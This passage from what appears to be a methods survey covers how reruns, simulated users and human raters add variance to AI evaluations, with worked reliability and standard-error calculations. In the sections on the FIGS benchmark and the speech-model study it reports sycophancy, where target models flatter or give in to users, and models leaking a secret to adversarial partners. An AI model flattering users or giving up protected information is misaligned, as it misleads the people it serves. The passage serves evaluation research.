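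Two studies measured, turn by turn, how much repeated conversations differ. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play a buyer who asked GPT-5.4 mini for product advice over four turns. The study ran each of ten opening prompts 15 times and compared the websites that GPT-5.4 mini retrieved. It measured the overlap between two runs as the number of websites retrieved in both, divided by the number retrieved in either. *RAG-DIVE* (Brehme, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The study ran a simulated user five times on the same documents and counted how many of the user's questions differed in meaning.

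| Turn | Overlap of websites between reruns (Jack and colleagues) | Distinct questions (Brehme and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .39 | 39% |
| 2 | .19 | 69.5% |
| 3 | .08 | 88.5% |
| 4 | .09 | 96.5% |
| 5 | – | 99% |

The buyer's opening message was the same in every run, so all the disagreement at turn 1 comes from the target model and its search tool. From turn 2 on, the buyer's messages also differ between runs.

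In RAG-DIVE, Brehme and colleagues repeated a set of 100 five-turn conversations ten times, and the share of correct answers stayed between .94 and .98. The standard deviation between runs was at most .03 on all six metrics, including in a second experiment with seven turns. Averaging alone would make the variation about this small. If 500 independent answers are each right 96 percent of the time, their average has a standard deviation of .009, and the measured value was .01. The system was also right so often that a change of subject had little chance to affect the score.

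*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with more failures, which gives a better idea of what happens in alignment evaluations. The test has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks with the target model for five turns. Some test for sycophancy, where the model gives in to the user or flatters them, and others for failures of empathy, where it ignores or distorts what the user has said about their feelings or situation. The researchers ran 200 scenarios three times with each of three target models, then had another language model compare the transcripts, which found that only 2 percent of pairs were essentially the same conversation. The judge's verdict changed between runs in 29 percent of sycophancy pairs and 23 percent of empathy pairs. Yet each model's sycophancy rate varied by only 3 to 5 percentage points across the three runs, and the ranking of the models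 never changed. The empathy rates varied more, by 4 to 11 points.

The share of changed verdicts is enough to predict how much a failure rate will vary. If a scenario fails with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With n scenarios and an average disagreement of d, the standard deviation of the failure rate between reruns is therefore

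√[d/(2n)]

If two runs of the same scenario disagree 29 percent of the time, run-to-run variation gives the overall failure rate a standard error of 3.8 percentage points when 100 scenarios are each run once. This is in line with the 3.6 to 4.1 points that Pulipaka and colleagues calculated. With all 390 sycophancy scenarios, the standard error is about 2 points. A single run of each scenario can therefore be enough to estimate a model's overall failure rate, but not its failure rate on any one scenario. Even five runs of a scenario with a true failure rate of 50 percent leave a standard error of 22 points.

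The model that compared the transcripts attributed 69 percent of the divergence to the simulated user, 21 percent to the target model and the rest to both. These attributions are weak evidence because they are one language model's judgments. The judge probably caused some of the changed verdicts too. Among sycophancy pairs where the target model's relevant behaviour was the same in both runs, 25 percent still received different verdicts. Each transcript was graded only once, so the data can't separate the effect of changes in the conversation from inconsistency in the judge's grading.

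### Conversations against scenarios in EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents, AI systems that handle spoken customer-service calls, on 213 scenarios with five conversations each. For four of the 12 systems, a judge model graded every conversation three times. These repeated gradings let the researchers use REML to separate each system's variance into differences between scenarios, between conversations and between gradings of the same conversation. The table gives each component's range across the four systems, as a percentage of the variance of a single grade.

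| Score | Scenarios | Conversations | Repeated grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed correctly | 33–47 | 53–67 | – |
| Faithfulness to policies and data | 21–42 | 40–65 | 14–21 |
| Progress through the conversation | 4–21 | 54–59 | 23–37 |
| Conciseness | 8–26 | 42–57 | 30–38 |
| Accuracy of spoken details | 0–21 | 69–80 | 10–28 |
| Timing of replies | 7–22 | 78–93 | – |

A dash means a program computes the score, so there is no judge to vary. Bogavelli and colleagues report that conversations contributed more variance overall than scenarios on all nine metrics they tested. The one exception among individual systems was GPT-Realtime-1.5's faithfulness, where scenarios contributed 41.9 percent of the variance and conversations 40.4 percent.

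*CyclicJudge* estimates that, for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, repeated conversations contributed only about an eighth as much variance as scenarios. MT-Bench's fixed questions would reduce the variance between repeated conversations, and its wide range of subjects would increase the variance between scenarios. An evaluator planning a test with a live simulated user should not rely on variance components estimated from a test with fixed questions.

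Bogavelli and colleagues also subtracted each system's average, pooled the systems and calculated intraclass correlations between scores from the same scenario. The correlations were .27 to .31 for task completion, .17 to .25 for faithfulness and close to zero for the accuracy of spoken details. They are lower than the scenario shares in the table because they reflect only difficulty common to all the systems. A scenario that is hard for one system and easy for another adds to both systems' scenario variance, but not to this correlation. In a separate analysis, this interaction between system and scenario made up 4 to 18 percent of the total variance.

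The conversations varied this much even though the simulated user was tightly controlled. It followed a decision tree for each scenario, and 12 percent of conversations were discarded and rerun after a check on its behaviour and speech. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the target system. But the simulated user still generated its own wording, and the design does not estimate its effect separately, so some of that variation may come from the simulated user.

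To choose the number of conversations per scenario, the researchers repeatedly drew one, two, three or four of the five they had recorded and recalculated each system's average. With three, the middle 95 percent of results for the accuracy pass rate spanned .034, which they considered small compared with the differences of .1 to .6 between systems. They therefore used three conversations per scenario for tests with accents and background noise, and five for the main results.

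This method makes the averages look more stable than they are. Draws of four from the same five conversations overlap heavily, and a draw of all five gives the same answer every time. When an evaluator draws k conversations from five without replacement, the variance of the average is too small by a factor of 1 − k/5. Undoing that gives more realistic widths:

| Conversations per scenario | Published width | Corrected width |
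|---|---|---|
| 1 | .085 | .095 |
| 2 | .053 | .068 |
| 3 | .034 | .054 |
| 4 | .020 | .045 |
| 5 | 0 | about .043 |

Three conversations still look adequate for differences of .1 or more, but the fifth did not remove the last of the error.

Repeated conversations are necessary when an evaluation measures consistency. EVA-Bench reports the chance that a system passes a scenario on a single attempt, on at least one of five attempts, and on all five. For a system built on GPT-5.4, the accuracy figures were .504, .809 and .217. If the system had the same .504 chance of passing every scenario, the last two figures would be .97 and .03, so it must pass some scenarios nearly always and others hardly ever.

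The figure for five passes out of five is probably too high, because Bogavelli and colleagues estimate it by raising each scenario's observed pass rate to the fifth power. If a scenario's true pass rate is 50 percent, the chance of five passes is 3 percent, but this method gives 11 percent on average when the observed rate comes from five conversations. Counting the scenarios with five passes would avoid the bias.

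### Aptitude and unreliability

Another way to describe variation between runs comes from the "lost in conversation" experiments by Laban and colleagues. They took tasks with complete instructions, split the instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task, as Handa and Azad (2026) report in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*

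Laban and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and calculated two figures from the scores. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves when a conversation goes well. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose two models both average 65 out of 100 on a task, but one usually scores between 60 and 70 and the other between 35 and 95. The second model has higher aptitude, 95 against 70, and six times the unreliability. In the experiments, most of the 39 percent drop came from higher unreliability rather than lower aptitude.

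Handa and Azad repeated the experiment with systems that look up documents before they answer. They split 750 questions into clues and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten language models and eight retrieval settings. When the systems searched with all the clues so far, answer quality was 11.7 percent lower in conversation than with the full question. Unreliability rose by 47 percent, while the strongest runs stayed fairly stable. The loss in quality may be an underestimate, because each conversation allows several attempts and is scored on its best answer.

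The rise in unreliability is harder to interpret because the conversations added a new source of variation along with the extra turns. A full question needs no simulated user, but in the conversations GPT-4o mini rephrased each clue before passing it on. Some of the 47 percent may therefore come from GPT-4o mini.

The two measures suit graded scores better than pass-or-fail safety verdicts. If a score can only be 0 or 1, any scenario with a pass rate between 10 and 90 percent has an aptitude of 1 and an unreliability of 1, so a model that fails 20 percent of the time looks the same as one that fails 80 percent. Measured unreliability also depends on the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the usual percentile calculation gives an average gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of about 1.8 standard deviations with five runs and 2.1 with ten, below the true gap of 2.6. Evaluators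 should therefore compare unreliability only between tests with the same number of runs.

### Changing the simulated user

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed the model that played the user, which none of these reruns did. It used 115 customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, a test of AI agents. The agent, always GPT-4o, completed 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of nearly 9 points between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, based on three runs with each. But it is also the largest of the six gaps between pairs of customer models, so that ratio somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

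This experiment used only one agent, so it can't show whether a different simulated user would change a ranking. Pulipaka and colleagues tested each of three target models with each of three simulated users, on 100 scenarios of each kind. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed.

| Score and target model | DeepSeek V4 Flash as user | Gemma 4 26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
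|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| Sycophancy: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 70 | 72 |
| Sycophancy: GLM 5.3 | 57 | 62 | 64 |
| Empathy: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Empathy: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40 | 54 | 63 |
| Empathy: GLM 5.3 | 10 | 12 | 31 |

These figures are enough for a small G study. Analysis of variance gives the following components, in squared percentage points:

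| Component | Sycophancy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | 219 | 313 |
| Simulated users | 2 | 133 |
| Interaction and sampling error | 7 | 11 |
| Eρ² with one simulated user | .97 | .97 |
| Φ with one simulated user | .96 | .69 |

The choice of simulated user hardly mattered for sycophancy. For empathy, it typically changed the failure rate by 11 or 12 points but did not change the ranking. Averaging over three simulated users would raise Φ for empathy from .69 to .87. These estimates are rough because they rest on three models and three users, but the pattern is clear in the failure rates.

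Pulipaka and colleagues examined scenarios that changed from pass to fail. They found that GPT-6 Astra, as the simulated user, restated its feelings over several turns and raised the personal stakes, which made a detached reply a more obvious failure, while DeepSeek V4 Flash asked cleaner, more analytical questions. The difference is therefore systematic rather than random noise. If one simulated user behaves more like the people the evaluator cares about, the score obtained with it is the better estimate, and averaging that score with those from two less realistic users would make the result worse.

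### Personas and real people

CoMPASS found that the persona had a small effect on its overall score, but other results depend heavily on who seems to be asking. To measure the persona's effect, an evaluator has to separate it from ordinary variation between runs. The audit by Jack and colleagues defines the effect as the share of recommendations that change when the persona changes. But single-turn recommendations overlapped by only .50 to .61 when the same prompt was run again, so many of them would have changed even with the same persona.

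*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses a better measure, which takes the overlap between recommendations to different personas and subtracts the overlap between two halves of the reruns for the same persona. A negative result means changing the persona makes more difference than rerunning the same one. The measure is slightly conservative because larger sets of reruns tend to agree better, and the comparison between personas uses all ten reruns while each half contains only five.

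Varying the personas and models of simulated users does not show whether any of them resembles a real user. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries do 18 of the τ-Bench tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Average success across the levels was 50 percent with the simulated user and 45.2 percent with participants in the United States, but the gaps were larger at some levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

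Part of the gap on the hardest tasks could come from how the researchers selected them. A task may fail five times in a row by bad luck, and such a task would probably succeed more often in five new runs with the same simulated user. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because 60 percent was already close to the average for all 115 tasks.

The agent's success rate also varied among participants. It succeeded with 50.6 percent of those who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. A single simulated user gives one success rate for both groups. To make a claim about users in general, an evaluator has to include this kind of variation in the universe of admissible observations, through better personas or real participants.

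### One frozen simulated user or several?

A benchmark with one frozen simulated user costs less to run, and new target models face the same user as earlier ones. Its supporters can also argue that it ranks models more fairly, because a user who is too gentle or too harsh affects every model. The empathy results support this argument, since the target models ranked in the same order with all three simulated users.

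This argument assumes that the interaction between target model and simulated user is small, which a benchmark with one simulated user cannot check. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction for spoken dialogue in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*. They paired three speech models with themselves and each other in 7,560 one-minute conversations, then calculated how much of the variation in each behaviour came from the model, its partner and the particular combination of the two. The table gives these shares as percentages, and the remainder involves the task.

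| Behaviour | Model | Partner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in during a short pause | 74 | 5 | 7 |
| Short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" | 49 | 12 | 32 |
| Interrupting successfully | 29 | 49 | 5 |
| Taking over at the end of a turn | 19 | 65 | 12 |

A test with one fixed partner would work well for measuring cutting in during pauses. It would give misleading levels for taking over at the end of a turn, which depends mostly on how the partner hands over. For short acknowledgements, it could also give a misleading ranking, because nearly a third of the variation is specific to particular pairs. These percentages come from three models and may not hold for a wider set.

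In one of the tasks, which resembles a safety test with an adversarial user, a model had to keep a secret while its partner tried to extract it. Raon leaked the secret in 63 percent of conversations with one attacker and 39 percent with another, while MiniCPM-o leaked it in 28 to 30 percent across all three attackers. All three attackers produced the same ranking of the three defenders, but the gap between the best and worst defender was 33 points with the strongest attacker and 11 with the weakest. An evaluator using one fixed attacker would therefore have identified the safest model here, but the size of its measured advantage would have depended on which attacker they chose.

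Kim and colleagues conclude that no single fixed partner is enough. That seems too strong for a benchmark that only ranks models. One frozen simulated user is reasonable there if the evaluator first tests a few target models with each of two or three simulated users and finds that the differences between models stay about the same. A single user is still a poor choice for setting a pass mark or estimating how often a model fails. The company that provides the model playing the user may also withdraw it, so an evaluator should test the replacement alongside the original while both are available.

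### Why intervals from reruns are too narrow

A confidence interval based on reruns of a whole benchmark leaves out error from the scenarios, the simulated user and the software around the model, because these stay the same in every run. Measuring how often a judge agrees with itself when rerun has the same weakness, since it also leaves out error from whatever stayed the same.

In EVA-Bench, an interval that leaves out error from the choice of scenarios is typically less than half as wide as the published one. With five conversations per scenario, variation between reruns alone gives an interval about .043 wide for a typical system's accuracy pass rate. The published 95 percent intervals are typically about .09 wide, which is close to what one would expect when the choice of scenarios also counts as error.

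The results from Seshadri and colleagues allow a similar calculation for the simulated user. After three runs, variation between runs leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points. The four simulated users' true averages differ by an estimated standard deviation of 3.8 points. When one simulated user stands in for simulated users in general, the standard error is therefore √(1.5² + 3.8²), or about 4.1 points. Unlimited reruns with the same simulated user would lower it only to 3.8 points.

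Intervals that leave out such sources of variance can make a leaderboard look far more certain than it is. A reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents in a computer terminal, covered 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The published intervals separated four of the pairs, but none remained separated once the intervals included variance from the choice of tasks and from the harness, the software that connects a model to the terminal.

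Resampling whole scenarios, as Jack and colleagues did with their prompts in the later parts of their audit, takes care of the scenarios. It can't take care of a simulated user that never varied. For that, the evaluator needs an estimate of σ²(u) from a small crossed experiment and can add it to the squared standard error from resampling:

SE² = SE²(resampling) + σ²(u)/nu

If the variance between simulated users is 133 squared points, as estimated for empathy failures, and the resampling error is 3 points, the standard error is 11.9 points with one simulated user and 7.3 with three. For the difference between two target models, simulated users add 2σ²(mu)/nu to the squared standard error, where σ²(mu) is the variance that depends on the combination of model and user. In the same experiment, this variance was too small to distinguish from sampling error.

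## How many human raters are needed?

Replacing one human rater with another can change a score. Averaging over several raters reduces the effect of any one rater's habits. The number needed depends on how closely raters agree and on whether the evaluator wants to label individual replies, estimate a target model's average, rank several models or describe the range of opinion.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

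Suppose several people score the same set of replies. Each score has a part that the raters share, with variance σ²(i) across replies, and a part peculiar to the rater, with variance σ²(e). The reliability of one rating is the shared part's fraction of the total:

ρ₁ = σ²(i)/[σ²(i) + σ²(e)]

Averaging k independent ratings divides σ²(e) by k and leaves σ²(i) alone. Rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

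ρₖ = kρ₁/[1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

Solving for k gives the number of raters that a target reliability requires:

k = [ρₖ/(1 − ρₖ)] × [(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁]

For a target reliability of .80, the first factor is 4, so you need four raters if ρ₁ is .50 and 16 if it is .20.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) provide values for ρ₁ in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems, varying the problem's severity and how directly the user described it. Four language models answered 90 messages each. After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

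| Factor | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of three averaged | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | .223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | .366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | .406 | 18 |
| Correctness | .204 | .434 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | .204 | .435 | 16 |
| Relevance | .256 | .507 | 12 |
| Actionability and encouragement | .274 | .532 | 11 |
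| Active listening | .295 | .556 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | .269 | .525 | 11 |

The pooled figure is higher than six of the eight figures it summarizes, probably because pooling counts differences between the factors' average scores as agreement. The plain average of the eight is .21, which would require 16 raters instead of 11. The figure for boundaries is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .051 to .123, which corresponds to 75 raters at the low end and 29 at the high end.

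Reliability can be low even when raters' scores are close. The psychiatrists' scores were, on average, only about half a point from their shared mean. But reliability also depends on how much the replies differ in quality, and the same half-point lowers it more when most replies are similar. A set that included some plainly dangerous replies would probably have produced higher reliability.

Other studies of safety ratings report better agreement, partly because they report it differently. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, reports an intraclass correlation of .87 with ten annotators. If that figure describes the average of all ten, as seems likely, the formula gives a single rating a reliability of about .40. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), 27 clinicians rated single turns from simulated conversations,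 and a single rating had a reliability of .31, so nine raters would be needed.

An evaluator has to choose k before knowing ρ₁, so a pilot helps. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) ran one for *PainterBench*, which collected creativity ratings for drawings by AI agents. They estimated a ρ₁ of .33 from 30 drawings, so seven raters would have been enough for their target reliability of .75. They used 12 instead, based on the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval, .21. In the main study, the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of .80, which implies a ρ₁ of about .25. With that ρ₁, seven raters would have reached only about .70.

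### What more replies can't fix

These counts are for labelling individual replies. If an evaluator only needs a target model's average over hundreds of replies, most of a rater's odd judgments cancel out, but the rater's general severity does not, because it affects every reply.

On boundaries, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and the strictest 2.13. With three raters, a gap that wide implies a standard deviation between psychiatrists of at least .84 of a point. One psychiatrist's average would therefore differ from the average for psychiatrists in general by about that much, no matter how many replies that psychiatrist rated. Getting the standard error down to .1 would take more than 70 psychiatrists. For six other factors, where the gaps were .41 to .73, the same calculation gives minimums of 5 to 14 psychiatrists. Three raters are too few to make these estimates precise, but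 the disagreement on boundaries is wide enough that a panel of three can't support an absolute claim about them.

A comparison between target models avoids this problem if the same people rate every model, because their severity cancels.

### Error or a difference in values?

The formula tells an evaluator how to estimate the average opinion. Whether the average is worth having depends on why the raters disagree.

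The strictest psychiatrist, C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that to score high, a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More broadly, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's cultural context.

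Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are principled positions, and that neither longer calibration nor a larger panel would reconcile them. Disagreement was also greatest where mistakes could do the most harm. Ratings differed from the shared mean by an average of .60 of a point for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by .46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The gap between the suicide and attention-deficit replies was statistically significant but small, with a confidence interval from .02 to .26.

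If the disagreement is error, 42 raters per reply is the right number for boundaries, and the evaluator should report their mean score. If it is a difference in values, the mean of 42 raters would be a precise estimate of a compromise that perhaps none of them holds. An average of 3 might mean that everybody finds the reply mediocre, or that half the panel finds it good and half finds it inadequate. An evaluator who thinks the raters differ in values should recruit enough people from each position to estimate that position's score, and report the scores separately. Combining the scores requires weights, and choosing the weights is a policy decision.

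The interviews are good evidence that A and C applied different standards, but the ratings can't show how much of the disagreement this explains. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that person's other characteristics. Nobody rated a reply twice, so a momentary lapse can't be distinguished from a settled opinion. A steady gap in severity can by itself make Krippendorff's alpha negative, so the value of −.20 for boundaries doesn't necessarily mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, as Jafari and colleagues suggest. The intraclass correlation was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists tended to rank the replies in a similar order but scored them at very different levels.

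Some disagreement is about what the rubric means, and an evaluator can remove it by asking more specific questions. A and C could give the same answer to "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?", leaving "Is that necessary?" as a separate question of values. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), the metrics on which human raters disagreed most included a count of the turns spent recovering from a problem, and the paper attributes the disagreement on these metrics to the rubric. Training doesn't remove all disagreement, though. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for adolescents, had two calibration sessions that helped them apply the rubric, but they still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety.

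### Adding rater groups to the design

To separate differences in values from individual noise, an evaluator can add the rater's group as a facet. Raters (r) are nested in groups (g), and every group scores every reply (i):

X = μ + i + g + r + ig + e

The term ig measures how differently groups judge particular replies, beyond any general difference in severity. The term e includes disagreement between individual raters. Adding raters from the same groups shrinks r and e but does not change ig.

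Suppose the variances are .25 for replies, .02 for groups, .05 for replies by groups, .08 for raters and .60 for the rest (these numbers are invented). Twenty raters from one group would then measure the opinion of the wider population with a reliability of .71, and even an unlimited number from that group would reach only .78. Twenty raters split evenly across four groups would reach .83. If the claim concerns only those four groups, the .05 for replies by groups is a finding to report rather than error.

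*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public data for this kind of analysis. In the study, 123 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity, judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each conversation had at most five turns, and the person in it had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. Because every rater judged every conversation, an analyst can estimate how severe each rater is and how groups differ without confusing these with differences in which conversations the raters saw.

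*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Of the 104 raters left after quality checks, 61 (59 percent) called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. The overall percentage is a poor summary of either Black or White raters' views, since 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence of a difference between the groups if the authors had not picked the conversation as an illustration.

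*GRASP* (2023) tests for a pattern across a whole dataset by taking the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else, and adds significance tests. The result depends on how raters are grouped. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which applies this ratio to ratings of AI-generated images, Generation Z raters as a whole scored 1.03, barely more agreement among themselves than with others, while Black Generation Z raters scored 1.38. For psychiatrists, clinical outlook may matter more than demographics, and Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start. A study with at least two people per outlook and a few repeated ratings could estimate the components that Jafari and colleagues could not.

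A large crowd can be reliable and still disagree with experts. In DICES, the crowd's majority label differed from a trust and safety expert's label on 34 percent of conversations, and in most of those the expert rated the conversation unsafe while the crowd rated it safe. Adding raters from the same crowd would only make the estimate of the crowd's view more precise.

### More items or more raters per item?

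With a fixed number of ratings, an evaluator can have many items rated once or fewer items rated several times. Two studies from 2024 seem to give opposite advice.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated ratings based on existing datasets and found that 5 to 10 ratings per item, already more than most datasets have, were too few for many common metrics. Even with 1,000 items, one metric based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators' ratings of translation systems to measure how often a repeated study would preserve every significant difference found in the original. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

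The advice differs because the two teams wanted different things from the ratings. For a mean over N items with K raters each, where every rating comes from a different person, the error variance is

σ²(i)/N + σ²(e)/(NK)

At a fixed total NK, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as N grows, so one rating per item is always best. Homan and colleagues, however, compared models that predict human ratings, such as safety classifiers, by how closely each matched people's opinion on each item, which requires a good estimate for every item. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 ratings with a total variance of 1 and a single-rating reliability of .20.

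| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the overall mean | Reliability of each item's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | .03 | .20 |
| 5 | 200 | .04 | .56 |
| 25 | 40 | .08 | .86 |
| 100 | 10 | .14 | .96 |

Both 2024 results fit this table. But Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, although the same few people often rate many items and bring the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied that case using DICES, D3code (4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries) and a collection of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. They simulated one model with labels drawn from the same raters as the human standard, and another that was identical except that a fixed share of its labels had been changed at random. They then asked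 how many ratings a test would need to detect the better model.

The DICES analysis drew raters in two ways. Tracking raters means drawing one panel and using it for every conversation, while ignoring them means drawing new raters for each conversation, as if no one had rated more than one. The table gives the smallest total, of those tried up to 50,000, that produced a significant result.

| Labels changed | Measure of fit to human labels | Ignoring raters | Tracking raters |
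|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Difference in label distributions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | Accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20% | Difference in label distributions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 20% | Accuracy of the most common label | 25,000 | Not reached |
| 20% | F1 score of the most common label | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Ignoring who gave each rating makes a test look more powerful than it is, by a factor of ten in the last row. Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who build evaluation datasets seriously consider using more raters per item. For distributions of opinion on DICES, the most efficient designs that tracked raters used 100 raters per conversation.

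Those 1,000 ratings would cover only ten conversations, and the simulation favours designs with few items and many raters. It added random errors to the weaker model's labels across all items, so any ten items would reveal the difference. Real models have particular weaknesses, as Anand's MT-Bench data showed, and a comparison on ten scenarios could easily miss them. The advantage of many raters also depended on the dataset. On the toxicity comments, one rater per comment was the most efficient design when the metric was the accuracy of the most common label.

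The best design therefore depends on the result the evaluator needs:

- **A ranking of target models** needs many scenarios, each rated once, with the same person rating all the models on a given scenario. In one of the two language pairs that Riley and colleagues studied, grouping the ratings in this way roughly doubled the stability of the rankings.
- **An average score** also needs many scenarios, but the ratings should come from many different people, because severity no longer cancels.
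- **The distribution of opinion** needs many raters per conversation. If half the population thinks a conversation is unsafe, 5 raters estimate that share with a standard error of 22 percentage points, 25 raters with 10 points and 100 raters with 5. Detecting a 20-point gap between two groups on one conversation takes close to 100 raters in each group.

### Rating long conversations

Rating every turn produces more data than rating a whole conversation, but it doesn't replace adding more raters. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone will probably mark it down at every turn. If that person's errors on any two turns have a correlation of .5, averaging over 12 turns reduces the error about as much as averaging two independent ratings. Turn-level labels can also be less reliable than whole-conversation labels, as the clinicians' labels in DistressBench were.

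A rater who reads the turns in order will judge each one in light of the earlier ones. After a dangerous second reply, a harmless third reply may look worse than it is, or look like a recovery. Hiding the earlier turns would prevent this, but many replies make no sense alone. DICES showed raters the whole conversation and asked most of its questions about the last reply only. To measure the influence of earlier turns, an evaluator could show some raters the same final reply after a different history. Scores for whole conversations are easier to check if the scorer has to identify the messages that determined them, as *SAFE-Teen* requires.

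Fatigue limits how much one person can rate. At the median of two minutes per conversation, a DICES rater would have needed nearly 12 hours to rate all 350. *MASCOT* (2026), which describes a system of several companion chatbots, capped each participant at ten comparisons. A low cap limits fatigue but makes it hard to tell a severe rater from one who was given bad conversations. Overlapping batches are a reasonable compromise. Each conversation goes to several raters, and each rater shares some conversations with others. The order should be random for each rater, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same scenarios or target models.

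Quality checks also need care, because they can remove raters who have reasons for their scores. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. If the second rule had been loosened to cover raters who gave nearly every conversation the same score, and applied to the boundaries scores, it would have removed psychiatrist C, who gave the same score 92 percent of the time for a stated reason.

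Estimating any of these effects requires a persistent identifier for each rater, which many public datasets leave out. The identifier can be an anonymous code. Ideally, the dataset also records the time of each rating and, where groups matter, the rater's group.

### Votes in preference benchmarks

For a single pair of models, the number of independent votes needed to distinguish a true win rate p from 50 percent is roughly

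n = 1.96/(p − .5)²

For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, a 60 percent win rate needs about 200 votes, 55 percent needs about 780, and 52 percent needs 4,900.

Votes from the same person are not independent if people have consistent tastes. With ten votes per person and a correlation of .1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 votes provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. *MASCOT* tested 200 choices as though they were independent, although each participant could make up to ten. At the same correlation, detecting a 55 percent win rate takes at least 79 voters, even if each one votes thousands of times. The prompts need to vary too, because votes on the same prompt can also be correlated.

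A 55 percent win rate can mean that everyone slightly prefers one model, or that 55 percent of people strongly prefer it and 45 percent strongly prefer the other. Telling these cases apart requires repeated votes from identifiable people.

Leaderboards combine votes on many pairs of models, usually with a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each target model a strength θ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first, then refitted the ranking without them to confirm the change.

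| Votes from | Votes removed | Total votes | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003 |
| Chatbot Arena, judge models | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018 |
| Search Arena, people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25 |
| MT-Bench, judge models | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67 |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those votes, the version that moved up had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

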